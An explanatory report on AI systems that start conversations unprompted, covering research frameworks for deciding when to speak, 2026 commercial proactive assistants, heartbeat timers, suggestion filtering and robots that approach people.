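# Machines that start conversations: proactive dialogue agents, reactive chatbots and how they are overseen

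## How does a system that starts conversations differ from one that only answers?

A chatbot is a computer program that converses with people in ordinary language, by text or by voice. Most chatbots are reactive, meaning they produce output only in response to a user's message or command. After replying, the program waits until the person sends another message, whether that takes seconds or months.

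Some newer assistants, robots and companion chatbots (chatbots built for a continuing personal relationship rather than mainly for tasks) can also speak first. Suppose a shop cuts the price of a television by $300 a few weeks after somebody buys it. A reactive chatbot can explain the shop's price-match policy if the buyer asks, but a buyer who hasn't seen the new price has no reason to ask. A proactive assistant with access to the buyer's receipts can detect the price cut, look up the policy and send a message offering to request a refund. This example comes from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a 2 December 2026 announcement about its proactive assistants, called dots.

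OpenAI made the general argument earlier, in *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025), which presented a feature that did research unasked and delivered personal updates based on a user's chats, feedback and connected apps such as a calendar. The company argued that asking questions limits people to what they know to ask for and leaves every next step to them. OpenAI was selling a product, but its point applies to the television buyer, who does not know there is anything to ask.

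A reactive system starts working only when a user's message arrives. A proactive system also responds to events such as timers, sensor readings and new emails, which are called triggers. After a trigger, the software chooses whether to send a message or stay silent. Watching for triggers uses computing power even while nobody is chatting. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave this computing demand as one reason for offering dots at first only to subscribers of the expensive Pro plan.

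### Initiation, steering and unasked action

People use "proactive" for several different abilities. Initiation means opening a conversation, or reopening one after silence, without a new message from the user. Steering means moving an open conversation towards a topic or goal that the system has chosen. Unasked action means doing work, such as searching, filing or booking, that nobody has requested.

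A system can have any one of these without the others. A medication reminder that speaks at eight each morning and then talks about whatever the listener likes initiates, but it does not steer or do work on anyone's behalf. A sales chatbot that waits for a customer's greeting and then turns the conversation to an extended warranty steers without initiating. A program that sorts incoming mail overnight acts unasked and sends no message. Dots also do some silent work. *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* (Southern, 2026) describes them reviewing connected apps and running scheduled checks between conversations. The television message combines initiation with unasked action, since the assistant looked up the shop's policy before writing. The assistant would also be steering if it then kept bringing the conversation back to a newer model.

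The distinction matters in practice because a control on one ability can leave another untouched. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) explains that users must review and authorise a purchase before a dot pays for it. That rule covers action, but not whether the dot may send a message at three in the morning or what it tries to talk the user into once they are talking.

In a mixed-initiative system, either the person or the system may take the lead at any moment. Such a system may also start conversations, but many do not. For example, a search assistant that responds to an ambiguous query with a question takes the lead for one turn in a conversation that the user began.

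### What researchers have meant by proactivity

Most academic work on proactive dialogue is about taking the lead in this way, within a conversation that is already open. *A Survey on Proactive Dialogue Systems* (Deng, Lei and colleagues, 2023) borrows its definition from research on behaviour in organisations, where proactivity means acting ahead of events. It defines an agent as proactive if it can "create or control the conversation", takes the lead rather than only responding, and anticipates how its moves will affect the user or itself. The word "create" allows for starting a conversation, but the research problems the survey reviews rarely involve it.

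The survey covers six problems. In open-ended chat, the system leads the user towards a preselected topic or responds to harmful remarks in a way that guides the conversation back towards social norms. In conversations about tasks, it bargains with or persuades a user whose goals differ from its own, or adds useful information that the user did not request. In information seeking, it asks clarifying questions or draws out the user's preferences. Some of these problems involve only a small step by the system, such as adding one fact or asking one question, while the rest require it to pursue an aim across many turns. None of the six is about deciding whether to start a conversation.

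In target-guided dialogue, the first problem, the system receives a target *t* that the user does not know. The conversation begins on an arbitrary topic, and the system must lead it to *t* through a series of turns that each sound natural. In the survey's example, the conversation moves from music to K-pop to the group Blackpink. To evaluate whole dialogues, researchers measure how often the system reaches the target within a given number of turns and how many turns it needs on average. Both measures start counting after the conversation has begun, so neither shows whether the user wanted it to start.

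The expanded survey, *Proactive conversational AI* (Deng, Liao and colleagues, 2025), adds systems based on large language models but still describes proactivity as the ability to lead conversations towards predefined targets or goals on the system's side, which this report calls steering. Readers of claims about "proactive dialogue systems" in this literature should therefore check which ability the researchers studied before applying the finding to an assistant that sends the first message.

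### When, why and how a system initiates

Two years before the first survey, Wadhwa and Zamani (2021) proposed a framework for conversations that the system starts. In *Towards System-Initiative Conversational Information Seeking*, they observed that researchers had studied clarifying questions but largely overlooked systems that open the conversation. Their framework classifies every such opening along three dimensions.

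A system that starts conversations does so either immediately or at a suitable time. It must warn of a nearby danger at once, but it can choose a convenient time to deliver personalised news.

A system can start a conversation for five purposes: to pass on new items from a stream of information, recommend something from an existing source, follow up a past conversation, contribute to a conversation among several people, or request feedback. Wadhwa and Zamani trace these purposes to three kinds of cause: new data arrives, the user's situation changes, or the developers update the system. An update can lead to an unusual sort of message, in which the system corrects an answer from weeks ago that a newly installed model has shown to be wrong. The urgency of a correction depends on the subject. If a user asked how many COVID-19 cases an institute had that day and the system answered zero, it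 should correct itself instantly if a case is discovered that afternoon, while other old mistakes can wait.

The initiation means covers the device (phone or loudspeaker) and the form of the message (text or image). It can include a request for permission, such as a light vibration before any words.

In this scheme, the moment of the television message is opportune, since an hour's delay does the buyer no harm, although a delay of several weeks might miss the shop's deadline for claims. Its purpose is to pass on new information, because the lower price has just appeared in a stream of changing prices. If the assistant had told the buyer last month that the shop never matches prices, the message would also be a follow-up that corrects an error. A text on the buyer's phone is a more suitable means than a loudspeaker in the living room, which would let everyone present hear what the television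 cost.

Wadhwa and Zamani turn the scheme into a pipeline of three functions, simplified here:

- φ(*p*, *c*, *C*) produces candidate openings from the user's profile and present situation *p*, the record of past conversations *c*, and all the information available at that time, *C*.
- ψ(*i*, *p*) = Pr(initiation = 1 | *i*, *p*) gives the probability of opening a conversation with candidate *i*, given the user's profile and situation.
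- γ(*i*, *p*) generates the wording for the selected candidate, which then goes to a suitable device.

A reactive chatbot works mainly from the message the user has just sent, but none of these functions needs one. A user may still start the process (Wadhwa and Zamani give the example of a bored person who asks to hear something), but the pipeline can run equally well without a request, using an estimate of what the person would want to know. The framework is a proposal, and the 2021 paper reports no test of whether people welcome the messages such a pipeline would send.

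### Intelligence, adaptivity and civility

In *Towards Human-centered Proactive Conversational Agents*, Deng, Liao and colleagues (2024) address which openings are acceptable, which a classification alone does not tell a designer. They point out that only the user initiates in a reactive exchange, while both the user and the system can initiate in a proactive one. Unless it is carefully designed, a system that initiates will strike people as intrusive. They say such a system needs three qualities.

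Intelligence here means the ability to anticipate how a task will develop and to plan ahead of the user's requests. An agent without it resembles a "well-intentioned but amateurish helper". Adaptivity is the ability to adjust the timing and pace of interventions to the user's current situation and changing needs. It includes patience and some representation of the agent's limits, so that the agent does not step in where it cannot help. Civility, which covers privacy, is the ability to recognise and respect physical, mental and social boundaries, whether they come from the user, the task or general ethical standards.

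The paper rates each of the three qualities as high or low, which gives eight types of agent, and nicknames each one. A "sage" rates high on all three and a "maniac" low on all three. The paper classes early versions of Siri and Alexa as "airheads", which adapt well enough but plan poorly and raise worries about privacy. More surprisingly, it classes target-guided dialogue, a prominent problem in the same lead researcher's 2023 survey, as a "cosseter", capable but overbearing. Abrupt changes of topic make it resemble aggressive selling, and the standard formulation of the problem doesn't restrict which targets the system may pursue.

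These ratings are based on a reading of the literature rather than measurements of users, and several are debatable. The paper's discussion of training data is more solid. Many datasets for proactive dialogue contain artificial user needs. Their makers removed information from clear questions to make them ambiguous, asked annotators to play people with imagined emotional problems, or assigned target words such as "blue" and "tired" without considering what a user might want to discuss. The paper argues that a model trained on such data may take the initiative whether or not a real person needs it to.

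Deng and colleagues wrote mainly about conversations already under way, but the qualities they describe also apply to starting one, where adaptivity and civility matter more. Someone who has just typed a question is awake, holding the device and expecting an answer. The recipient of an unprompted message (any message or spoken remark that a system sends without a pending user request) may be asleep, driving or in company. OpenAI says that since 19 November 2026, users who connect their health information can have a dot suggest another workout time when a meeting gets in the way, or remind them about preventive care based on their medical records. A workout suggestion would fail on adaptivity if it arrived during the meeting, and a reminder about a medical screening would fail on civility if it appeared on a phone on a shared desk, even if the advice was sound and the hour convenient.

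### The assistants of autumn 2026

By the autumn of 2026 four large American companies offered general assistants that run between conversations. Google's is the oldest. It appeared in May as Gemini Spark and was renamed Gemini Tasks in October, according to Steele (2026) in *Gemini can now handle task requests for free*. Meta launched Muse on 8 September, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide*. Three weeks later OpenAI announced dots, a set of "always-on agents", in *Introducing dots*. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, reports that each dot has its own cloud computer and browser and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. On 21 October Anthropic opened a research preview of Claude Duet, an app for professionals and small-business owners, which it announced in *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026).

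Access has changed so quickly that descriptions only weeks old are already wrong. Until 2 December, individual subscribers needed the Pro plan to use a dot. OpenAI then opened dots to its $20-a-month Plus plan worldwide and to users in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. Only eligible Pro users can exchange texts with a dot, according to oaoage's *dots* (2026), a Japanese summary of the changes. Google made Tasks free in six countries on 17 November, though its newer features start in the United States, according to Woodward's *Put Gemini to work for you* (2026). A week later, Sood (2026) reported in *Google Messages gets Gemini Tasks integration* that Gemini could start text conversations with American users in a test version of Google's messaging app, using RCS, a successor to SMS.

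| Assistant | What triggers contact | Channel for unprompted messages | Who can use it, early December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dots (OpenAI) | Findings in connected apps and on websites, such as a higher internet bill or a scheduling conflict | Phone notifications; iMessage or RCS texts for eligible Pro users | Plus, Pro and Business subscribers worldwide; on by default for Enterprise | OpenAI; Ortiz; oaoage |
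| Muse (Meta) | – | – | Launched 8 September; not yet open to consumers in Europe | Faisal |
| Claude Duet (Anthropic) | A brief each morning; anything in connected apps that needs the user's attention | Duet app on iOS and Android; claude.ai | US Pro and Max subscribers, through the waitlist that opened on 21 October | Anthropic |
| Gemini Tasks (Google) | Price drops, deliveries, subscription renewals, travel plans; a daily briefing | RCS texts in the Google Messages beta, US only | Free in the US, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia and India | Sood |

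The triggers in the table differ in how much the user has specified beforehand. Someone who asks Gemini to track the price of a flight has given a standing instruction, but the later alert still counts as initiation because no new message precedes it. With Duet's morning brief, the user knows the hour and the general purpose, but the software selects the items. A user may specify even less before the contact begins. Ortiz, a reporter who had been sceptical of such agents, tapped the dots tab, completed the setup and entered nothing else, and a dot then began sending notifications about things it had flagged. Ortiz found them impressive, but one reporter's good experience isn't evidence of how often other people receive messages they don't want.

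### A message without a request

Someone reviewing a reactive chatbot can compare each reply with the request that prompted it and ask whether the reply was accurate, whether it answered the question, and whether the system should have refused. An unprompted message has no such request, so the reviewer also has to consider whether the recipient wanted it. The buyer may not have wanted the text about the television, even if every detail in it was correct.

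A reviewer can look for substitutes. A standing instruction works well where one exists, as with the flight price. The permissions a user granted during setup show which data the assistant was allowed to read, but someone who let it read their calendar has not necessarily agreed to receive messages about it. The person's reaction is of limited help. Wadhwa and Zamani list seven kinds of response to a system's opening, among them a request to postpone, a change of subject and a refusal to go on. They treat a refusal as safe evidence against the message but warn against treating silence the same way, since a person may find a message useful and have nothing to add.

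A system that starts conversations has to judge the person's circumstances at that moment, including whether silence would be better. It can send a message when the person does not want or need one (a false alarm), or stay silent when the person would have wanted one (a missed need). Somebody can examine the text of a false alarm afterwards, but a log of sent messages contains no trace of a missed need.

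## How does software decide whether and when to speak first?

After each trigger, the software must decide whether to send a message, without knowing if the person wants one. Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, worked out a way to make this decision in the 1990s, and designers still build on it.

Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), listed the main problems with software assistants of the time. They guessed badly at what users wanted, ignored the benefits and drawbacks of acting, acted at poor moments, and gave users too few ways to call on them or correct their work. A famous example was Microsoft's Office Assistant, introduced in Office 97, an animated character usually remembered as the paperclip nicknamed Clippy. It offered unprompted tips while people were working, and many of them criticised or mocked it.

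The Office Assistant grew out of Lumiere, a research project that began at Microsoft in 1993. The Lumiere prototypes tracked a user's actions in a program such as Excel and estimated what help the user might need with a Bayesian model, which revises probabilities as evidence arrives. They also estimated the probability that the user would welcome an interruption. Help appeared only when that probability passed a level the user had set on a slider from "bother me less" to "bother me more". It came in a small window that did not interrupt typing and closed with a short apology if the user ignored it.

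*The Lumiere Project* (Horvitz et al., 1998) describes its prototypes as the basis for the Office Assistant. According to Horvitz's later web page, *Lumiere Project*, Microsoft used the Bayesian model only to answer users who asked for help. The Office team wrote fairly simple rules for when the character should appear unasked, and Horvitz's group feared these would distract people. This account comes from a researcher whose design Microsoft only partly adopted, and it gives no results comparing the two versions. It suggests that the product was better equipped to find relevant help than to judge whether the help was worth an interruption.

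### The threshold for speaking

Horvitz's 1999 paper uses LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft's Outlook email program, to show how software can decide whether to speak first. When the user opened an email, a classifier trained on about 1,000 messages estimated the probability that the user would want to check the calendar or make an appointment. Depending on that probability, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar with a draft appointment filled in.

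The choice between speaking and silence has four possible outcomes, since the person may or may not want help in either case. Give each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is for the user, and let *p* be the probability that the person wants help. Then:

- expected utility of speaking = *p* · u(speak, wanted) + (1 − *p*) · u(speak, unwanted)
- expected utility of silence = *p* · u(silent, wanted) + (1 − *p*) · u(silent, unwanted)

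Now let *B* be the gain from a wanted message and *C* the loss from an unwanted one, both measured against silence. Speaking is the better choice when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*. The two sides are equal at the threshold

*p*\* = *C* / (*C* + *B*)

and the software should speak only when *p* is above it. The numbers below are invented to show how the threshold moves.

| Situation | Loss *C* | Gain *B* | Threshold *p*\* |
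|---|---|---|---|
| User awake and free | 2 | 6 | 0.25 |
| User asleep | 18 | 6 | 0.75 |
| User awake and free; operator counts 1.5 of its own benefit per contact | 0.5 | 7.5 | 0.0625 |

If somebody is awake, a message is worth sending when there is more than a one-in-four chance that they want it. Waking somebody does more harm, so the same message needs a chance of more than three in four. In Horvitz's less drastic examples, deep concentration on another task raises the threshold, while being in a hurry lowers it because a rushed user loses more when help fails to arrive. Software that speaks aloud in a shared room would also have to consider the harm to everybody else who hears it.

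The last row of the table shows what happens when the company running the assistant has an interest of its own. Suppose every contact brings people back to the app, and the company values that at 1.5 whether or not they wanted the message. The apparent loss from an unwanted message falls from 2 to 0.5, the apparent gain from a wanted one rises from 6 to 7.5, and the threshold drops to a quarter of its former level. When *p* is 0.1, a message leaves the user worse off by 1.2 on average (0.1 × 6 − 0.9 × 2), but the company's 1.5 makes the total positive, so the software sends it. If the company valued each contact at 2, the threshold would be zero and the software would speak whenever there was any chance that the user wanted it to. The model that estimates *p* stays the same, so testing its accuracy would not reveal the change in the threshold.

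LookOut could also ask before acting. A question usually annoys an uninterested user less than an unwanted calendar window does, but it is slower for a user who wants the calendar. For example, asking might gain 5 when the user wants help and lose 1 when the user does not, while acting might gain 6 and lose 2. Asking would then beat silence once *p* passes 1/6, and acting would beat asking once *p* passes 1/2. Asking first is less useful to a system that starts conversations, because a question such as "Would you like some news?" is itself an unprompted message. A less intrusive signal is closer to a middle option for such a system. In manual mode, LookOut could put a red check mark on its icon when it would otherwise have acted, and the user could hover over the icon to see the action it would have taken.

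Horvitz treated the timing of an offer as a partly separate problem. The team recorded how long people spent on an email before they opened the calendar themselves, and found that longer emails called for longer waits, up to a point where the wait levelled off. LookOut delayed its offers to match. It could also learn one person's reading pace or wait for a fixed time the user had chosen. Users could directly set the thresholds for asking and acting, or enter their own values for the outcomes.

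### Plans the software can withdraw

The threshold rule settles one decision at a time. An assistant that stays in touch for weeks also has to manage messages it has planned but not yet sent. Yang (2026), in *Proactive AI*, gives the example of a user who mentions having a job interview the next day. The assistant schedules a good-luck message for the morning. The user then says the interview is cancelled, but a simple timer sends the message anyway.

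Yang's framework uses a timeline of events instead of strictly alternating turns. The software stores the dated history of the conversation, a queue of future actions, the time of its next periodic wakeup, and the settings for unprompted contact. A new user message or a queued action that has come due can trigger a decision. The periodic wakeup, which Yang calls a dialogue pacemaker, covers the remaining case, when both sides have said goodbye and the queue is empty.

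At each decision point, the software passes any unhandled user messages and due actions together to a planner, which is a language model. The planner can propose messages to send now, add actions to the queue, and change or cancel actions already there. It can also propose to say nothing, which counts as a valid plan.

A queued action is either a Send or a Reconsider. A Send contains a drafted message and suits short delays, during which the wording is likely to stay appropriate. A Reconsider contains only a time for the planner to look at the situation again. Yang recommends it for follow-ups hours or days away, since a message drafted that far ahead may no longer fit.

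When a scheduled Send comes due, the planner must check it against the latest conversation and then confirm, cancel, rewrite or postpone it. Ordinary code, separate from the language model, rejects any plan that leaves a due action unresolved. It also discards a plan if the user writes again while the planner is still working, and the next attempt includes the new message.

When no user message is awaiting an answer, the code applies one more check, a contact permission. This is a fixed rule outside the language model, written as the function allow(*t*), that determines whether the software may send an unprompted message at time *t*. It can take into account the user's authorisation, quiet hours and limits on the number of messages. The planner cannot override a refusal, even if it finds a good reason to write at 3 a.m. Yang leaves the content of the rules to whoever runs the system, so a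 company could satisfy the framework with an allow(*t*) that permits contact around the clock.

In the interview example, the user sends two messages, one about the interview and one about feeling nervous, and the planner handles both in a single decision. It replies, queues a preparation tip as a Send for 20 seconds later, and queues a Reconsider for two hours later to judge whether more preparation or some rest would help. Before the 20 seconds are up, the user writes that the interview has been cancelled. That message triggers a new decision, and the planner removes both queued actions and responds to the news. A wakeup that evening produces no message because the user has asked for space. Two days later, another wakeup leads the assistant to check in, although the user has written nothing since.

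The recheck removes one cause of stale messages, but it depends on the planner deciding correctly. The code can verify only that the planner dealt with every due action, not that it did so sensibly. If the language model misread the cancellation and confirmed the preparation tip, the plan would still pass.

Yang demonstrates the system with an open-source prototype and the interview dialogue. The paper reports no user study and does not measure how often the planner catches a stale message or picks a welcome moment. It therefore supports the claim that such a system can be built, but gives no evidence about how people would experience it.

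### An obligation to make contact

A periodic wakeup gives the software another chance to speak, but the planner might choose silence every time. Yang therefore adds a rule called bounded silence that the user can enable. It sets a deadline for the software's next contact, based on the user's preferences and any limits on message frequency. Each message the software sends resets the deadline. Once the deadline has passed and allow(*t*) permits contact, the code rejects any plan that contains no message, though the planner still decides what to say. If the deadline falls during quiet hours, the software waits until they end, then immediately requests a new decision. Switching the rule off cancels the obligation to send a message.

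One argument for bounded silence is that a series of reasonable silences can add up to neglect. A student might ask a tutoring program to follow up on their algebra, but on any given day the follow-up can wait until tomorrow, so the student may never hear from the program again. Bounded silence lets the student rule this out in advance. Because the obligation to speak is in ordinary code, people can also inspect it and predict when it will apply.

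But the rule changes the outcome only when the planner would otherwise have stayed silent. In Horvitz's terms, it lowers the threshold to zero at the deadline, however unlikely it is that the person wants a message. The planner must then find something to say, so it may send vague check-ins or reopen subjects the person had dropped. In the interview example, the planner kept quiet in the evening because the user had asked for space. With a deadline of a few hours, and contact otherwise allowed, the rule would have required a message anyway. The deadline is the same whether the person has gone quiet because they are busy, ill or tired of the assistant.

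The bounded silence rule is easiest to defend when the user has chosen both the rule and its interval, and when a request for space suspends it. Yang makes the user's choice a condition of the rule, but leaves requests for space to be handled by the external permission. If an operator turned the rule on by default with a short interval, the system would keep contacting people who had stopped replying.

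### Heartbeat timers

Many assistants use a much simpler method, a timer called a heartbeat that runs the language model at regular intervals. The documentation for OpenClaw, a program for running a personal assistant that can send messages through apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram, describes a typical version. Every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with some kinds of Anthropic login, the program sends the model a standing prompt to read a short checklist if there is one, follow it, and reply with a fixed all-clear code if nothing needs attention. The program discards replies that contain only the code and treats all others as alerts. It delivers alerts to an outside messaging app only if the owner has chosen one.

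Owners can also limit contact by restricting heartbeats to certain hours, such as 9 a.m. to 10 p.m. There is no restriction by default, so someone who turns on delivery and changes nothing else could receive an alert at any time of night.

A 30-minute heartbeat wakes the model 48 times a day, and each wakeup costs money. OpenClaw estimates that sending the full conversation history can take about 100,000 tokens (the fragments of text by which providers usually charge) per wakeup, which would come to 4.8 million a day. Leaving the history out reduces each wakeup to between 2,000 and 5,000 tokens, but the model then can't see what the user said earlier. In the interview example, a model woken without the history could wish the user luck with an interview on its checklist, because the cancellation appeared only in the conversation.

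Small details of the program can also cause missed needs. OpenClaw drops a reply that starts or ends with the all-clear code if the rest of the reply is 300 characters or fewer. The documentation says that alerts should not contain the code. If a model mistakenly put it before a short warning about a cancelled flight, the owner would not receive the warning.

Yang's periodic wakeup is a kind of heartbeat, but the queue holds several separate plans that later events can change. A heartbeat system, as Yang points out, typically schedules only its next decision. OpenClaw's heartbeat also lacks an explicit threshold. The model judges in words whether something "needs attention", so an owner who receives too many alerts can rewrite the prompt or lengthen the interval but cannot raise a threshold like *p*\*.

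### Scoring remarks before making them

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts*, do use a numerical threshold, though for a different quantity. They studied group chats, where it is often unclear who should speak next. Earlier systems tried to predict the next speaker from the preceding messages. When a message addressed a particular person, the language model GPT-4o predicted the next speaker correctly 70% of the time. When anyone could answer, its accuracy fell to 12%, about the same as random guessing. Such open messages made up 95% of the chat data.

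The researchers then asked 24 people, in groups of three, to hold four ten-minute chats and afterwards explain, message by message, why they had spoken or held back, looking for reasons that could not be seen in the messages alone. Participants most often cited relevance to their own knowledge and interests (77 mentions). They also spoke to fill a gap in information, to correct a misunderstanding quickly, or to keep a fading conversation going. They held back to avoid repeating a point or crowding out quieter members.

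The resulting method has five stages:

1. A new message, or ten seconds without one, acts as the trigger.
2. The software retrieves stored memories that relate to the latest message.
3. A language model writes several short candidate remarks, which the researchers call thoughts.
4. The model lists reasons for and against making each remark, then rates it from 1 to 5.
5. If the floor is open and the best remark scores above a set threshold, the software posts it. Cutting in when somebody else is due to speak requires passing a separate threshold for interruptions.

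The paper calls the score "intrinsic motivation", but it is a rating that a language model produces from written criteria and need not mean that the system wants anything. The software also multiplies the score by 1.02 for every time step since it last spoke. A remark that starts at 3.3 would pass a threshold of 4.09 after 11 silent steps, even if it had become no more relevant. This is a gentler form of bounded silence, because waiting makes a message more likely but not compulsory.

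To test the method, Liu and colleagues simulated 100 chats among AI participants, half with the new method and half with next-speaker prediction. Ten people each compared five pairs of chats and preferred the new method 82% of the time. This result doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because the systems also composed their remarks differently. The older method used a fixed character description, while the new one drew on its candidate remarks.

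In a second study, six pairs of people chatted on Slack, a workplace messaging service, with three versions of the system. Six of the 12 participants liked a moderately active version best, four preferred one that talked constantly, and two preferred one that spoke only when a remark scored highly, which seven rated the worst. The participants had agreed to a ten-minute social chat, so an extra remark was little trouble to them. The same threshold on a phone during working hours could produce far too many messages. The researchers set their thresholds by trial and error, and report that the system sometimes missed good openings or interrupted too abruptly.

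The method is also designed for a conversation already in progress. Software can infer something about whether a remark would be welcome from a ten-second pause in a group chat, but almost nothing from ten seconds of silence if the person closed the app yesterday.

### Learning from accepted offers

Software can also learn when to speak from records of how people responded to earlier offers. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) applies this approach to GitHub Copilot, which displays suggested code in grey when a programmer pauses. Like a proactive dialogue agent, Copilot has to decide whether to show something nobody has requested, although it isn't holding a conversation here.

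The researchers, who included Horvitz, measured value in time. A suggestion costs the programmer the time needed to read it, plus any delay while it loads. If the programmer accepts it, it saves the difference between writing the code from scratch and correcting the suggestion. The software should hide a suggestion when the probability of acceptance is below

*P*\* = (reading time + delay) / (writing time − editing time)

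Suppose there is no delay, reading the suggestion takes 5 seconds, editing it takes 10 and writing the code would take 30. The threshold is then 5/20, or 0.25. Horvitz's formula gives the same answer, because a rejected suggestion loses 5 seconds and an accepted one saves 15.

The team could not predict these times well, so it predicted whether programmers would accept a suggestion and chose cautious cut-offs for hiding one. Its data covered 535 programmers at Microsoft and almost 169,000 suggestions. One classifier estimated the chance of acceptance before Copilot generated a suggestion, which could save the computing time needed to generate it. When that estimate was too uncertain, Copilot generated the suggestion and a second classifier judged it. On past data, the method could have hidden about 25% of the suggestions, and programmers had rejected about 95% of those. A less cautious setting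 would have hidden 53%, and programmers had rejected 91% of those. GitHub later added a minimal version of the filter to Copilot, but the study does not show whether hiding suggestions made anyone more productive.

In a smaller experiment, 21 programmers reviewed their own sessions and labelled what they had been doing when each suggestion appeared, such as thinking or checking documentation. A classifier predicted acceptance with 62% accuracy without these labels and 84% with them. Whether a suggestion is welcome evidently depends a good deal on what the person is doing at the time, which the software often cannot observe.

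Acceptance is also an imperfect target. Mozannar and colleagues took correct solutions to 164 programming problems and tested which opening portion of each solution a model trained on acceptances rated highest. Once the model had at least one line of the solution, the portion it rated highest fell within the first fifth of the text for more than 60 of the problems. For at least 40, it was just the first token. A short fragment is easy to accept because it contains little that could be wrong. A chatbot trained to maximise replies might similarly learn to send easy openings such as "How was your day?", whether or not they helped the person.

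A person may accept a message they did not need. Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, therefore estimate two probabilities, that the person needs help and that the person would accept the offer. Their software speaks when

*p*(accept) ≥ *C* / (*C* + *p*(need) · *M*)

where *C* is the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a missed need. Take *C* = 2 and *M* = 6. If the person certainly needs help, a 25% chance of acceptance is enough. If the chance of need is only 10%, the required chance of acceptance rises to about 77%. When the researchers removed the estimate of need and relied on acceptance alone, the reported rate of false alarms rose from 23% to 62.5%. Other language models supplied most of the judgements behind these figures, although volunteers checked a sample and usually agreed.

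The formula also needs calibrated probabilities. When the software gives an event a 30% chance, the event should happen about 30% of the time. When Fu and colleagues tried the cost-based threshold on a model they had not trained or adjusted for this, it performed worse than a fixed threshold of 0.5. Weighing costs can therefore lead to worse decisions if the probabilities are unreliable.

Rejections are no easier to interpret. In *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026), a language model simulates the user. When an assistant offers to schedule a meeting based on a new email, the simulated user may have seen only the first few words of the notification, so it may ignore the offer and open the email first. Recording that response as a refusal would teach the assistant that the offer was unwelcome, when it had only come too early. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a survey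 of wearable assistants, similarly warns against treating every dismissal as a lasting preference.

A live filter also limits the data available for improving it. Copilot had displayed every suggestion, so Mozannar and colleagues could count the good ones their method would have hidden. Once a filter is running, programmers cannot accept or reject the suggestions it hides. The researchers recommend a keyboard shortcut that reveals a hidden suggestion. Each use would also record an occasion when the programmer wanted help and the software had shown nothing.

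## How does a robot open a spoken conversation?

To start a spoken conversation, a robot must find someone within earshot who is free to talk, move to where that person can see it, show that it is about to address them, and only then speak. The attempt can fail at any of these steps. A text message reaches its recipient's phone wherever they are and stays there until they choose to read it. When a robot speaks, everyone nearby hears it, and they can't skim what it says or save it for later.

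A robot's body also gives its software information that a phone app usually lacks. A robot with a camera can detect whether anyone is there, which way they are walking and whether they are facing somebody else. To do this, it has to watch people before they have spoken to it.

### Approaching a person who is walking past

In *How to Approach Humans?* (2010), Satake, Kanda and colleagues tried to make a robot start conversations with people walking through a shopping mall. Their first, simplistic approach failed in two ways. Some people did not notice the robot even when it spoke to them. Others noticed it but did not talk to it because they could not tell whether it was trying to start a conversation.

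The researchers designed a new model to prevent these failures. It predicts where people will walk, chooses one of them, plans a path towards that person, and signals without words that the robot intends to talk.

Prediction matters because people usually walk faster than such robots drive. Suppose a shopper walks at 1.2 metres a second and the robot moves at 0.6 (invented speeds). If the robot heads for the shopper's present position, it will arrive after the shopper has gone and be behind them, out of sight. It needs to head for a point further along the shopper's path that it can reach first. A shopper 10 metres from the meeting point takes a little over eight seconds to get there, so the robot must start within 5 metres of that point, which rules out many of the people in view.

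Approaching from the front addresses the first failure, because the shopper can see the robot before it speaks. A signal such as turning to face the person addresses the second. In a field trial at the mall, the new model started conversations significantly more often than the simplistic approach. That measure does not show whether shoppers welcomed the conversation.

### Robots driven by language models

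Language models have made it much easier for a robot to keep a conversation going, but there is less evidence about robots that start one. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 86 studies of robots that use language models, published between 2021 and August 2025. It coded 24 of them as involving "social initiation", a broad category that includes approaching people, explaining the robot's abilities before a task and making small talk. Only eight of those 24 also appear in the review's list of field deployments, and the review classes four of the eight as fully autonomous.

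The review reports some support for robots speaking first, since people tend to prefer robots that explain what they can do without being asked. It also warns that small talk can create an unwanted obligation. Someone who came to do a task may feel rude ignoring a robot that has asked about their day.

Some designers avoid the problem by letting the user decide when to start. *Botson* (2026) describes a low-cost robot that runs on GPT-4o and waits for the user to press a button, so there is no doubt the person wants to talk. According to the paper, robots still struggle to open conversations themselves partly because social situations are complex.

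Pineda, Kushwaha and colleagues (2026), in *RoboCafé in the Open*, tested a robot that speaks first, a coffee-making arm in a university building. It greeted customers after they ordered on a touchscreen, so it did not have to approach anyone. It used a depth camera to detect whether somebody was still at the counter. It ignored speech when nobody was visible and stopped volunteering remarks when the customer stepped away. On days when the researchers chose its sociable setting, it also made small talk and tried once more if the customer went quiet.

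The robot took 148 orders over 12 days, and 46% of them came from customers who were with other people. Its designers had planned for one customer at a time. The software counted the people in view but did not use the number, and it could not tell who was speaking. In the sociable setting, the robot answered anything it heard while a face was visible, so it could reply to a comment one friend made to another. The robot took a median of 10 turns in group orders and 3 in solo orders. When five members of one group ordered within 16 minutes, it opened five separate conversations.

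The robot also recognised only 16 of 40 return visits, because its software relied on the email address each customer typed. Its most frequent customer typed different gibberish each time and was always greeted as a newcomer. Another customer told the robot to stop speaking and then switched off its loudspeaker. The software kept composing replies and logging them as spoken because it could not detect the refusal.

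A robot that improvises can also cause offence. *Why Report Failed Interactions With Robots?!* (2025) warns that a robot able to respond more readily and proactively is much more likely to make remarks that people find misplaced or even harassing. It also describes a robot that greeted a visitor at a public demonstration, hit them while gesturing as they scrolled on its tablet, and continued without acknowledging the contact.

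### Joining a conversation among several people

In a group, people are already talking to each other, and the software has to decide whether they need it. *Jarvis* (Oh, Hiraki and colleagues, 2026) describes a speech agent that has no body but joins Zoom meetings as an extra participant. It is designed for groups discussing a document, such as a contract or a research paper, and it speaks up when the group gets a fact from the document wrong or needs one that nobody can supply. Its remarks are unprompted, but because the conversation is already open, this is mixed initiative rather than initiation.

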